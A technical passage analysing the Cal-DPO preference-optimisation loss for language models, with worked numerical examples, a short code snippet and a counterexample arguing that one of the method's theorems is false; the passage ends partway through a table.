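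Instruction-tuned models have usually been through several kinds of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate preference training. Huang and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The table shows the share of all questions answered with at least 95% confidence. The last column is calculated from the other two.

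| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Supervised fine-tuning quadrupled the number of confident errors, and DPO then more than doubled it. Confident correct answers also became more common at each stage, so confidence remained informative, though less reliable than before.

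Longer DPO training did more damage. In one Mistral-7B-Instruct run, ECE rose from 0.282 after one pass through the data to 0.410 after ten, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to DPO's incentive to widen the margin without limit. When they capped the margin, accuracy held steady but ECE still rose to 0.363, so margin growth seems to be only part of the explanation.

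Xiao, Hou and colleagues also point to the margin. They argue that training on preference pairs makes a model favour the chosen response more strongly than people do, and that this overconfidence carries over to multiple-choice questions. They compare human preferences with π(y_w|x)/(π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)), which depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. This ratio stays the same if both probabilities fall by the same factor, so the overconfidence is a different fault from likelihood displacement.

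DPO can also lower ECE, depending on the starting point. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Averaged over seven tasks, its ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.117 with DPO and to 0.034 with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. DPO raised accuracy by three percentage points, which would explain about two thirds of the drop in ECE if the model was overconfident throughout. But DPO also slightly reduced the chance that a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one, from 0.806 to 0.785.

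### Matching log ratios to rewards

*Cal-DPO* distinguishes its own use of the word from confidence calibration. Its Definition 1 calls a policy's implicit reward "scale calibrated" if

log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = r(x, y)/β

for the prompts and responses in the data. This is a condition on how far each likelihood has moved from the reference model. It doesn't require better responses to be more likely than worse ones, or confidence to match accuracy.

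Suppose a test consists of questions with two possible answers, and the reference model always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1. Set β = 1, with a reward of 1.39 for the correct answer and −0.41 for the wrong one. Here are three models that training might produce:

| Model | Probability of the correct answer | Correct answer more likely | ECE | Log ratios equal r/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
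| A | 0.6 on every question | always | 0.4 | no |
| B | 0.7 on 70% of questions, 0.3 on the rest | 70% of the time | 0 | no |
| C | 0.4 on every question | never | 0.6 | yes |

Model A ranks the answers perfectly but is underconfident, because it assigns 60% probability to answers that are always right. Model B has perfectly calibrated confidence but ranks the wrong answer first on 30% of the questions. Model C is scale calibrated but gets every question wrong if it gives the answer it assigns the higher probability.

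Model C is also the optimal policy for these rewards and this β. With a reward of 1.39, the optimal policy multiplies the correct answer's probability by e^1.39, or about 4. Any larger increase would add more to the KL penalty than to the expected reward. The reference model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.1, so Model C raises it only to 0.4, and the wrong answer is still more likely. A scale-calibrated policy has changed by the right amount for the reward, but that may not be enough to make its answers good.

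### The missing log Z(x)

Model C can satisfy Definition 1 only because the example's rewards make Z(x) equal to 1: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. For other rewards, the optimal policy's log ratio is

ρ*(x, y) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Definition 1 omits the last term, although Xiao, Yuan and colleagues include it when they introduce the implicit reward earlier in the paper. If every response had a log ratio of r(x, y)/β, each would have probability π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and these probabilities would sum to Z(x). Since probabilities must sum to one, Definition 1 can hold for every response only if Z(x) = 1.

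Subtracting β log Z(x) from every reward for a prompt always makes this true, and Rafailov and colleagues showed that this shift changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. So implicit rewards can be calibrated exactly, and a policy whose implicit rewards are calibrated for every response is the optimal policy.

Scale calibration also requires the log ratios to be at the right level, but the comparisons don't determine that level, so the shift is hard to know. This unknown constant can also differ for each prompt, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

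A single correction for the whole dataset wouldn't solve this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of choosing whether to keep or replace an engine, with β = 0.5. When the engine's mileage is low, the implicit rewards are 0.76 below the true ones, so a reward of 1 for keeping it appears as 0.24. They are 0.10 too high when the mileage is high.

A few stored responses also provide little information about Z(x). *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that this lack of information is a compelling explanation for likelihood displacement. Losses in which Z(x) cancels do not train the model to preserve a good estimate of it.

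*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) gets round the problem by changing the reward. Z(x) depends only on how rewards are distributed over the reference model's responses, so the method replaces each reward with its quantile in that distribution. The best response then scores 1 and the median response 0.5. If no single response dominates, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, which gives

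Z(x) = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, log Z(x) is 7.70, so the exactly calibrated log ratio is 10 − 7.70 = 2.30 for the best response and 5 − 7.70 = −2.70 for the median one. Only about the top 23% of responses should gain probability. A chosen response above the median but outside this top group should lose probability, even though Definition 1 without log Z(x) would give it a target above 5. However, the quantile method needs a numerical score for each response, which a preference dataset may not contain.

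### Two responses with equal reference probabilities

When the data contain only preferences, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues assign a reward of 1/2 to every chosen response and −1/2 to every rejected one, without measuring either reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rewards would mean that the chosen response in every pair wins 73% of the time. Dividing the rewards by β gives targets of 1/(2β) and −1/(2β), and the Cal-DPO loss penalises the squared distance of each log ratio from its target.

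Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 0.1. Then Z(x) = 0.5e⁵ + 0.5e⁻⁵ = 74.2, and log Z(x) = 4.31.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target log ratio, r/β | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| Probability needed to reach the target | 74.2 | 0.0034 | |
| Optimal log ratio, r/β − log Z(x) | 0.69 | −9.31 | 10 |
| Optimal probability | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | |

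The chosen response would need a probability of 74 to reach its target, which is impossible. The rejected response can reach its target, but it would then be 74 times as likely as under the optimal policy. Both rows of log ratios have a margin of 10, so the error is entirely in their level.

Rewards of 1/2 and −1/2 are symmetric around zero, but the optimal log ratios are far from symmetric. The chosen response can at most double its probability, while the rejected one should become about 11,000 times less likely. Subtracting β log Z(x), or 0.43, from both rewards would correct the targets to 0.07 and −0.93 without changing the difference between them.

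### A ceiling on each log ratio

No probability can exceed one, so for any response

ρ(x, y) ≤ −log π_ref(y|x)

With a reference probability of 0.5, the ceiling is log 2, or 0.69. Most real responses have far lower probabilities, because each token multiplies the response's probability by a number below one. The table shows the ceiling for four invented responses and whether the chosen response's target lies below it.

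| Length in tokens | Typical token probability | Ceiling | Target 5 (β = 0.1) | Target 50 (β = 0.01) | Target 500 (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | no | no | no |
| 25 | 0.9 | 2.6 | no | no | no |
| 200 | 0.8 | 45 | yes | no | no |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 693 | yes | yes | yes |

For the 200-token response, a log ratio of 5 is a modest change, raising the typical token probability from 0.80 to 0.82. The impossible probability in the two-response example therefore doesn't show that a target of 5 is unreasonable for ordinary chat answers. The target is more of a problem for short, predictable answers, such as a single word or a stock refusal.

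Lowering β raises the target but not the ceiling. At β = 0.001, the 200-token response would need a log ratio of 500, more than ten times its ceiling. The 1,000-token response could reach 500 only if its typical token probability rose from 0.50 to 0.82, which would require the model to memorize much of the text.

Rejected responses have no such limit, because their log-probabilities can fall indefinitely. Any of them can reach a target of −500. With a small β, the model can therefore reach the targets for rejected responses but cannot reach many of the targets for chosen responses.

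### Pairs drawn from the reference model

Targets can also conflict even when each one is below its own ceiling. The two targets in each pair, 1/(2β) and −1/(2β), average zero. Over responses drawn from the reference model, the log ratio averages −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is the averaging limit from the previous section. This average is zero only if the policy hasn't changed, and then every log ratio is zero instead of ±1/(2β). So no policy can meet the targets on all the pairs that the reference model might produce.

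This conflict has the same source as the missing log Z(x). If the rewards average zero over the reference model's responses, the optimal log ratios average −log Z(x), so

log Z(x) = KL(π_ref ‖ π*)

In the two-response example, both sides equal 4.31. The term that Definition 1 leaves out grows as the optimal policy moves further from the reference model.

*Cal-DPO* describes the two responses in a pair as "typically sampled from the reference policy", which is the case where the limit applies. But its reasoning experiments use pairs from UltraFeedback, which other models wrote. If μ is the distribution that such responses come from, the average log ratio is

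average of ρ = KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π_θ)

This is positive if training brings the policy closer to μ than the reference model was, and zero if the policy ends up as far from μ as the reference model was. The average can therefore be zero even if training changed the policy.

For example, suppose another model wrote both responses in a pair, and the reference model gives each a probability of 10⁻²⁰. At β = 0.1, meeting both targets would multiply the chosen response's probability by about 148 and divide the rejected one's by the same factor. The chosen response would still have a probability of only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the policy could meet both targets with almost no change to the rest of its distribution, and it would almost never write that response. Any visible benefit would have to come from similar responses also becoming more likely.

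Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses brings the reference model closer to μ, which now denotes the distribution of chosen responses alone. The average log ratio of chosen responses can't exceed the remaining divergence, KL(μ ‖ π_ref), so if the reference model already imitates them well, their log ratios can't average 5 on new prompts.

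## How the calibration term changes training

Cal-DPO adds a squared penalty on each log ratio to a DPO-style loss. Many of the penalty's targets cannot be reached, but a training step depends only on the direction and size of the penalty's gradient. The penalty splits exactly into an IPO-style loss on the margin and a second penalty on the sum of the two log ratios. With this second penalty, the two likelihoods can no longer fall together without raising the loss. But it takes effect only after they have started to fall, and it is weakest at the small values of β that Xiao and colleagues typically used.

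### The Cal-DPO loss

For one preference pair, the loss is

L_Cal-DPO = −log σ(ρ_w − ρ_l) + (ρ_w − 1/(2β))² + (ρ_l + 1/(2β))²

The first term is DPO's logistic loss without β, so its gradient shrinks much faster as the margin grows. At a margin of 10, the gradient weight is still 54% of its starting value in DPO with β = 0.1, but less than 0.01% without β.

The two squared terms together are the calibration term, which pulls the log ratios towards the targets from the previous section, 5 and −5 at β = 0.1. In code, the loss is short:

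```
rho_w = policy_logp(chosen)   - reference_logp(chosen)
rho_l = policy_logp(rejected) - reference_logp(rejected)
a = 1 / (2 * beta)

loss = -log_sigmoid(rho_w - rho_l)
loss = loss + (rho_w - a)**2 + (rho_l + a)**2
```

Xiao and colleagues describe the change as one extra line of code on top of DPO. In the code that Rafailov and colleagues published, β multiplies the margin inside the logistic loss, so a developer also has to remove that β.

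At the start of training, the logistic term in Cal-DPO's loss is 0.69, while the calibration term is 50 at β = 0.1 and 500,000 at β = 0.001, so most of the loss comes from the calibration term.

### Reward scores instead of fixed targets

If each response has a reward score r(x, y), the general form of the penalty is (ρ − r(x, y)/β)², where the scores replace the assumed rewards of 1/2 and −1/2. The target margin can then be wider for a clear win than for a narrow one. This could matter for UltraFeedback, whose binarized version uses the answer that GPT-4 scored highest as the chosen response and a random one of the other three as the rejected response. Some pairs are therefore close to ties, but the fixed targets set the same margin for all of them.

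Using raw scores brings back the problem of the reward's level. Suppose a judge gives two answers 8 and 6 out of 10. At β = 0.1 the targets are 80 and 60, so the penalty would push the rejected answer's likelihood up enormously. Subtracting the pair's average score first gives targets of 10 and −10.

### A penalty on the margin and a penalty on the sum

For any two numbers p and q,

p² + q² = ½(p − q)² + ½(p + q)²

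Write a for 1/(2β), and let p = ρ_w − a and q = ρ_l + a. Then p − q is ρ_w − ρ_l − 2a, and in p + q the targets cancel. This gives

(ρ_w − a)² + (ρ_l + a)² = ½(ρ_w − ρ_l − 2a)² + ½(ρ_w + ρ_l)²

The margin part, ½(m − 1/β)², is IPO's squared loss with a target of 1/β instead of 1/(2β). Halving β in IPO gives the same target, so only the sum part, ½(ρ_w + ρ_l)², is new. It equals 2s², where the level s is the average of the two log ratios. A pairwise loss does not constrain s, but this penalty keeps it near zero.

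The two policies from the earlier three-response example show the difference. Policy A gives the chosen response a probability of 0.5, and policy B gives it 0.05, but both have a margin of 2.30. At β = 0.1:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| ρ_w and ρ_l | 0.51 and −1.79 | −1.79 and −4.09 |
| Margin part | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Sum part | 0.8 | 17.3 |
| Calibration term | 30.4 | 46.9 |

Unlike the pairwise losses, the calibration term is much lower for policy A, and the whole difference comes from the sum part.

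Xiao and colleagues write that the targets ensure that the chosen response becomes more likely than under the reference model and the rejected one less likely. This holds if training gets far enough. When ρ_w is negative or zero, the chosen response's squared term is at least a², as is the rejected response's term when ρ_l is positive or zero. So once the calibration term for a pair is below a², which is half its starting value, ρ_w must be positive and ρ_l negative. At β = 0.1, the term must fall from 50 to below 25. Above that level, the chosen response can still be less likely than under the reference model.

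*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) penalises the sum without using squared targets. It keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a penalty, with its own coefficient λ, for any change in the sum of the two log-probabilities. Holding that sum at its reference value is the same as holding ρ_w + ρ_l at zero. If ρ_w + ρ_l is exactly zero and the margin m is positive, then ρ_w is m/2 and ρ_l is −m/2, so the chosen response has gained probability relative to the reference and the rejected one has lost it. Asadi and colleagues prove the same result for constraints built from any monotonic function of the two probabilities.

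In their example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01. The pairwise loss is zero whenever the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one, so probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 give zero loss, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. If the sum of the log probabilities must also stay at its reference value, the only solution is about 0.063 and 0.0032. The chosen response is then roughly three times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one roughly a third as likely.

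### The same formula in SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, reached the calibration term by another route. Their method, SPPO, treats training as a game in which the model tries to beat its own previous version. In each round the model writes several responses to a prompt, a preference model estimates how often each one beats the others, and a squared loss pulls each response's log ratio towards

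(P − 1/2)/β

where P is the response's win probability and the previous version of the model serves as the reference. (They write η for 1/β.) With only one pair and a definite winner, P is 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, and the loss is identical to the calibration term. Cal-DPO is therefore SPPO's pairwise loss with a logistic term added, applied to stored data. Wu and colleagues also had the same motive, that a loss on the gap leaves the individual log ratios free.

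Wu and colleagues' derivation justifies the 1/2 better than *Cal-DPO* does. If a response's reward is its win probability P, the optimal log ratio is P/β − log Z(x). Estimating Z(x) would take extra samples and many more comparisons, so they replace log Z(x) with the constant 1/(2β). Under this interpretation, the chosen and rejected responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and the targets do subtract a normaliser, but it is the same for every prompt.

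The constant 1/(2β) equals log Z(x) only if every response wins half its comparisons on average. Otherwise it is too small, because a model's responses beat one another half the time on average, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. If the responses have a strict ranking and none of them dominates, their win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the quantile rewards of the previous section. Then log Z(x) is 7.7 at β = 0.1, where the constant is 5, and 993 at β = 0.001, where the constant is 500. This makes both targets too high, by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 493 at β = 0.001, so the approximation gets much worse as β shrinks.

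In practice, SPPO also relies less on a single comparison than Cal-DPO does. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons has a target of 0.1/β in SPPO, but 0.5/β in Cal-DPO if it is the chosen response in a stored pair. *S-SPPO* (2026) further adjusts the size of SPPO's targets based on how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning.

### Cal-IPO and Cal-SLiC

Xiao and colleagues add the same two squared terms to the IPO loss and to the log-ratio hinge that they call SLiC:

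L_Cal-IPO = (m − 1/(2β))² + (ρ_w − 1/(2β))² + (ρ_l + 1/(2β))²

L_Cal-SLiC = max(0, 1 − βm) + (ρ_w − 1/(2β))² + (ρ_l + 1/(2β))²

In Cal-IPO, the IPO term is lowest at a margin of 1/(2β), while the calibration term is lowest at 1/β. Their sum is lowest at 2/(3β), with log ratios of 1/(3β) and −1/(3β). At β = 0.1 these are about 3.3 and −3.3, so even a perfectly trained Cal-IPO policy misses the calibration targets of 5 and −5. Halving β in only the IPO term would make both terms lowest at the same margin.

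Cal-SLiC has no such conflict, because the hinge reaches zero at a margin of 1/β, which is also the calibration term's target. But the hinge hardly affects training. Its gradient weight is β, while the calibration term's weight starts at 1/β, so at β = 0.001 the hinge starts with a millionth of the calibration term's weight. The logistic term in Cal-DPO is larger but still tiny, at 1/2,000 of the calibration term's weight. With a small β, Cal-DPO and Cal-SLiC are nearly the same loss, so any large difference between their results would have to come from something other than the formula.

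### How hard the term pushes on each response

Differentiating the two squared terms gives the weights d_w and d_l, which set how strongly a training step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down:

d_w = 1/β − 2ρ_w

d_l = 1/β + 2ρ_l

The logistic term adds σ(−m), at most 0.5 early in training, to both weights. Otherwise, each weight depends only on its own response, unlike in DPO and IPO. Chen and colleagues call losses of this form disentangled. As a response becomes less likely, its weight grows if it is the chosen response and shrinks if it is the rejected one. If ρ_l falls below −1/(2β), the weight on the rejected response turns negative, which can't happen in DPO, and the calibration term starts to make that response more likely again.

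Subtracting one weight from the other shows what the sum part does:

d_w − d_l = −2(ρ_w + ρ_l)

The weights differ only when the sum of the log ratios is not zero. The sum is zero at the start of training, so the first step weights the two responses equally, as a DPO step does, and has the same gradient coupling. If that step lowers both likelihoods, the sum becomes negative and the chosen response gets the larger weight.

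In the earlier coupling example, the squared gradient lengths were 4 and 9 and the inner product was 5, so d_w/d_l had to be between 1.25 and 1.8. The table applies the calibration term's weights to that pair.

| β | ρ_w | ρ_l | d_w | d_l | d_w/d_l | Effect of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | both fall |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 11 | 7 | 1.57 | chosen rises, rejected falls |
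| 0.1 | −2 | −4 | 14 | 2 | 7 | both rise |
| 0.001 | −12 | −26 | 1,024 | 948 | 1.08 | both fall |

At β = 0.1, the correction takes effect quickly and can overshoot. When the log ratios are −2 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one, the calibration term has almost stopped pushing the rejected response down, and coupling with the chosen response raises its likelihood. At β = 0.001, much larger falls in the log ratios barely change the balance between the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one. Even after the chosen response has lost 12 units of log-probability, the next step still lowers it.

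### How far the chosen response falls before it recovers

Holding the two gradients' lengths and the angle between them fixed makes it possible to follow this pair through a whole run. Real gradients change during training, so the exercise illustrates the effect of β and doesn't predict any actual curve. With very small steps, and ignoring the logistic term, the log ratios follow

rate of change of ρ_w = 4(1/β − 2ρ_w) − 5(1/β + 2ρ_l)

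rate of change of ρ_l = 5(1/β − 2ρ_w) − 9(1/β + 2ρ_l)

Both start at zero. The chosen response falls at first, turns when d_w/d_l reaches 1.25, and then climbs towards its target.

| β | Lowest ρ_w | ρ_l at that point | Final ρ_w and ρ_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.13 | −0.9 | 5 and −5 |
| 0.01 | −1.3 | −9 | 50 and −50 |
| 0.001 | −13 | −90 | 500 and −500 |

An IPO loss with the same target margin as the calibration term, 10 at β = 0.1, would take the same pair to −3.3 and −13.3 and leave it there. So for this pair, the chosen response recovers only because of the sum part.

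The depth of the fall is proportional to 1/β. At its lowest point, the chosen response keeps 88% of its reference probability when β = 0.1, but only about two millionths when β = 0.001. The final values in the last row exceed the ceiling for most responses, so a real run couldn't complete the recovery shown there.

Weights near 1,000 do little to make up for this, because Xiao and colleagues use RMSprop, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Multiplying the whole loss by 100 therefore hardly changes the steps, though the ratio of the weights still matters. So reaching the turning point at β = 0.001 would take about 100 times as many steps as at β = 0.1, and a run could easily end during the fall.

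When 1/β is 1,000 and the log ratios are in the tens, every pair gets nearly the same weight, even if the model already ranks it correctly by a wide margin. This removes most of the weighting that helps keep DPO-trained models from degenerating, though the calibration term still has a finite target and places some restraint on the sum.

Xiao and colleagues nevertheless report that a small β typically worked better, and that too large a β kept the policy close to the reference model and hurt performance. They also report that the chosen responses' log ratios rose under Cal-DPO and fell below zero under DPO. The sum part could readily explain that contrast at β = 0.1, but it is a less convincing explanation at β = 0.001, where the weights stay nearly equal until the log ratios have drifted by hundreds. In pairs with weaker coupling, equal weights already raise the likelihood of the chosen responses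 without the correction. But DPO also has equal weights, so the contrast would then have to come from how the two losses weight different pairs, or from other training settings.

### What the single coefficient has to do

Xiao and colleagues say that Cal-DPO works "without any additional hyperparameters". It does have the same number as DPO, since both use only β. C-3DPO and methods that add a likelihood term need another coefficient.

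However, β has a different role in Cal-DPO from the one developers tune it for in DPO. In DPO it scales the margin inside the logistic loss, while in Cal-DPO it sets the size of the targets. The size of the targets then affects how strong the calibration term is relative to the logistic term and how soon the sum part takes effect. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Xiao and colleagues searched five values from 0.001 to 0.1 and call 0.001 typical for their experiments, so the DPO default was the highest value they tried.

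*Cal-DPO* also reports that β "plays an important role" in the results, so users have to retune it when they adopt the method. In principle, this is no worse than with DPO. *β-DPO* (2024), which proposes adjusting β during training, documents how sensitive DPO is to its value, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* adds that this sensitivity is greatest when the quality of the pairs varies.

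The lack of any further coefficient also restricts Cal-DPO. A more general loss would keep a β inside the logistic term and put separate coefficients on the margin and sum parts. Cal-DPO fixes the β inside the logistic term at 1 and the other two coefficients at ½. A developer who wants a wide margin has to choose a small β, which also delays the correction to the sum. In the last row of the table of weights, where β is 0.001 and the ratio is 1.08, multiplying only the sum part by about 5 would raise the ratio to 1.5. The likelihood of the chosen response would then stop falling without changing the target margin, but this requires the extra hyperparameter that Cal-DPO was meant to avoid.

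## Whether the calibrated loss still leads to the optimal policy

Xiao and colleagues conclude from two theorems that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, Cal-DPO converges to the same policy as DPO and RLHF, which is π*, the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). The inequality in their second theorem is false as stated, as an example with two responses shows. Their conclusion still holds for an idealised version of the loss if the rewards have the right level, but it fails for the loss with fixed targets that they recommend for preference data.

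### Forward and reverse KL divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so there are two ways to measure how far a policy is from π*:

forward KL: KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = Σ_y π*(y|x) log [π*(y|x) / π_θ(y|x)]

reverse KL: KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log [π_θ(y|x) / π*(y|x)]

Forward KL averages over the target's responses, and reverse KL averages over the policy's own. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, explains that forward KL becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the target might produce. Under reverse KL, a response that the policy never produces adds nothing to the sum. Forward KL therefore favours policies that spread over all the target's peaks ("mode-covering"), while reverse KL lets a policy settle on one peak with little penalty ("mode-seeking").

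Suppose the target has two good answers and one bad one, and the model can represent only the two policies below.

| | Good answer 1 | Good answer 2 | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread policy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Concentrated policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread policy, even though that policy gives the bad answer 40% of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the policy that puts almost no probability on one of the good answers.

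*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, associates supervised fine-tuning with forward KL divergence and reinforcement learning with reverse KL. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) associates DPO with forward KL and argues that reverse KL suits alignment better because it leads a model with limited capacity to capture the target distribution's main peak. Xiao and colleagues agree, and present Cal-DPO as an offline method with the mode-seeking behaviour of RLHF.

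The distinction matters only when the model can't represent π*, because both divergences are zero at π* and positive everywhere else. Even then, it can mislead. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) points out that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning also determines what the target looks like, and finds that a weak penalty tends to make the target concentrated whichever direction of KL it uses. At Cal-DPO's typical β of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the target has few peaks to cover.

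### The population loss and Theorem 1

The theorems concern a population loss, which averages over every response the reference model could write and uses each response's true reward. For one prompt it simplifies to

L_pop = −Σ_y π*(y|x) ρ(x, y) + Σ_y π_ref(y|x) [ρ(x, y) − r(x, y)/β]²

The first sum is the contrastive part and the second is the calibration part. Xiao and colleagues write the contrastive part with a denominator that sums the policy's probabilities over all responses, which is always one.

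Theorem 1 says that the contrastive part has the same optimum as reward-weighted maximum likelihood, which is supervised fine-tuning with a weight of w = exp(r/β)/Z(x) on each response drawn from the reference model. This is correct, because the contrastive part equals

KL(π* ‖ π_θ) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref)

and the second divergence doesn't depend on the policy.

The theorem also shows that the contrastive part lowers the probability of poor responses, which weighted likelihood doesn't do because its weights are all positive. In the contrastive gradient, each response has the weight w − ŵ, where w is its likelihood weight and ŵ is π_θ/π_ref. In the three-response example from the first section, with β = 1, the likelihood weights are 1.57 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.21 for C. At the start of training ŵ is 1 for every response, so the contrastive weights are 0.57, −0.42 and −0.79.

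But the extra push doesn't change the full gradient. The average of ŵ∇ log π_θ over the reference model's responses is the gradient of the policy's total probability, which is zero because the total is always one. The two losses differ only by a constant, so their gradients must be identical, although Xiao and colleagues state that the gradients differ. Weighted likelihood already makes poor responses less likely, because normalisation lowers their probability when better responses gain it.

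The push has an effect only when training uses a few sampled responses instead of all of them. It can then reduce noise, because at π* the weight w − ŵ is zero for each response, whereas the weighted-likelihood pushes cancel only on average. In a loss on pairs, the push acts directly on the rejected response, as in DPO.

### Theorem 2 and a two-response test

Theorem 2 is what would make Cal-DPO mode-seeking. After cancelling the terms that appear on both sides, it says

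KL(π_θ ‖ π*) ≤ L_pop

If this were true, lowering the population loss would put an ever tighter limit on the reverse KL that RLHF minimises.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, both with a reward of zero. The reference model assigns a probability of e⁻¹⁰, about 0.000045, to the first and the remaining probability to the second. Because both rewards are zero, π* is the reference model and Z(x) is 1. Another policy gives each response a probability of one half.

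| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π*) | 4.31 |
| Contrastive part (here equal to the forward KL) | 0.69 |
| Calibration part | 0.48 |
| Population loss | 1.18 |

The theorem requires the reverse KL to be at most 1.18, but it is 4.31, so the bound fails here. The policy's worst error is making the first response about 11,000 times too likely. This error dominates the reverse KL because the policy produces that response half the time. It hardly affects the population loss, which weights the response by its tiny probability under the reference policy.

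### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof starts from a valid inequality. An earlier form of it appears in work on speech recognition and translation. In *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained models on outputs sampled in proportion to their exponentiated reward, which minimises forward KL, and compared this with maximising reward. They showed that the forward and reverse KL divergences differ by a quarter of the difference between two variances, each taken under a distribution between the policy and the target.

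Xiao and colleagues bound this difference by a quarter of a plain sum of squares:

KL(π_θ ‖ π*) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_θ) + ¼ Σ_y [ρ(x, y) − r(x, y)/β]²

In the two-response test, the last term is 21.8, so the inequality holds (4.31 ≤ 22.5). The next line of the proof replaces this term with the average of the same squares under the reference model, which lowers it from 21.8 to 0.48. This replacement is valid for every policy only if each response has a reference probability of at least ¼, which allows at most four possible responses. A language model's responses usually have probabilities many orders of magnitude smaller.

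The proof has a second error, which is easier to repair. It treats the contrastive part as the forward KL and omits the term −KL(π* ‖ π_ref). If the rewards in the three-response example are shifted so that Z(x) = 1, the population loss at π* is −0.19 while the reverse KL is zero, so the bound fails even at the optimal policy. Adding the constant back would fix this without changing training.

The weighting error is harder to fix. When Z(x) = 1, the reverse KL is exactly the policy's average of ρ − r/β, so it can't exceed the square root of the policy's average of (ρ − r/β)². In the test, this gives a valid limit of 6.6. But estimating this average requires samples from the policy as it changes, and Cal-DPO is an offline method. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) relates errors in the two directions for policies learned from bounded rewards, but with a constant that grows exponentially with the bound.

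So the claim that Cal-DPO minimises an upper bound on the RLHF objective has no valid proof. Cal-DPO may still give good results, and its calibration term penalises errors on responses that the reference model often generates. It protects much less against a policy that drifts to responses the reference model would rarely generate, which is the danger in harmful likelihood displacement.

### Whether both parts point to π*

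A loss can have its minimum at the optimal policy π* without bounding the reverse KL. If the rewards are shifted so that Z(x) = 1, π* meets every calibration target and also minimises the contrastive part of the loss. A model that can represent π* therefore reaches it by minimising the population loss, so the conclusion about convergence still holds in this case.

Without the shift, the two parts disagree. The three-response example has Z(x) = 1.73 with its original rewards of 1, 0 and −1:

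| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy π*, also best for the contrastive part | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Best for the calibration part | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Best for the whole population loss | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

No policy can reach all three calibration targets, so the policy with the lowest loss spreads the error across them. It would equal π* only if every log ratio missed its target by the same amount, log Z(x). But the squared penalty leads to larger misses for the most likely of the responses that gain probability, because lowering their log ratios frees the most probability. The resulting policy is flatter than π*. The differences are small in this example, but they don't shrink with more data.

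### From the population loss to stored pairs

Developers can't compute the population loss, so Xiao and colleagues estimate it from the two responses in a pair. They first replace each sum over all responses with a sum over those two. The contrastive part becomes a logistic loss with a soft label, which treats the chosen response as the winner with probability

σ((r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β)

The pairwise loss is smallest when the margin is (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β, which is the optimal policy's margin, so its target is still correct so far.

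Next they set the rewards to 1/2 and −1/2, which makes the soft label σ(1/β). They then let β go to zero, so the label becomes 1, but they keep β finite in the calibration term because its targets of 1/(2β) and −1/(2β) would otherwise become infinite. This is inconsistent, but it makes little numerical difference because the soft label is already 0.99995 at β = 0.1.

The fixed rewards are a bigger problem. At β = 0.1, they set a target margin of 10 for every pair in favour of whichever response happened to win, but the optimal margin for a true reward gap of 0.2 is only 2.

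Collecting more labels for each pair removes the noise but not the mismatch. Take a pair with a true reward gap of 1, so the better response wins 73% of the time, and assume both responses are unlikely enough for their log ratios to move freely. At β = 0.1:

| Loss, averaged over many labels | Margin at its minimum |
|---|---|
| DPO, which matches the RLHF optimum | 10 |
| Logistic term of Cal-DPO | 1 |
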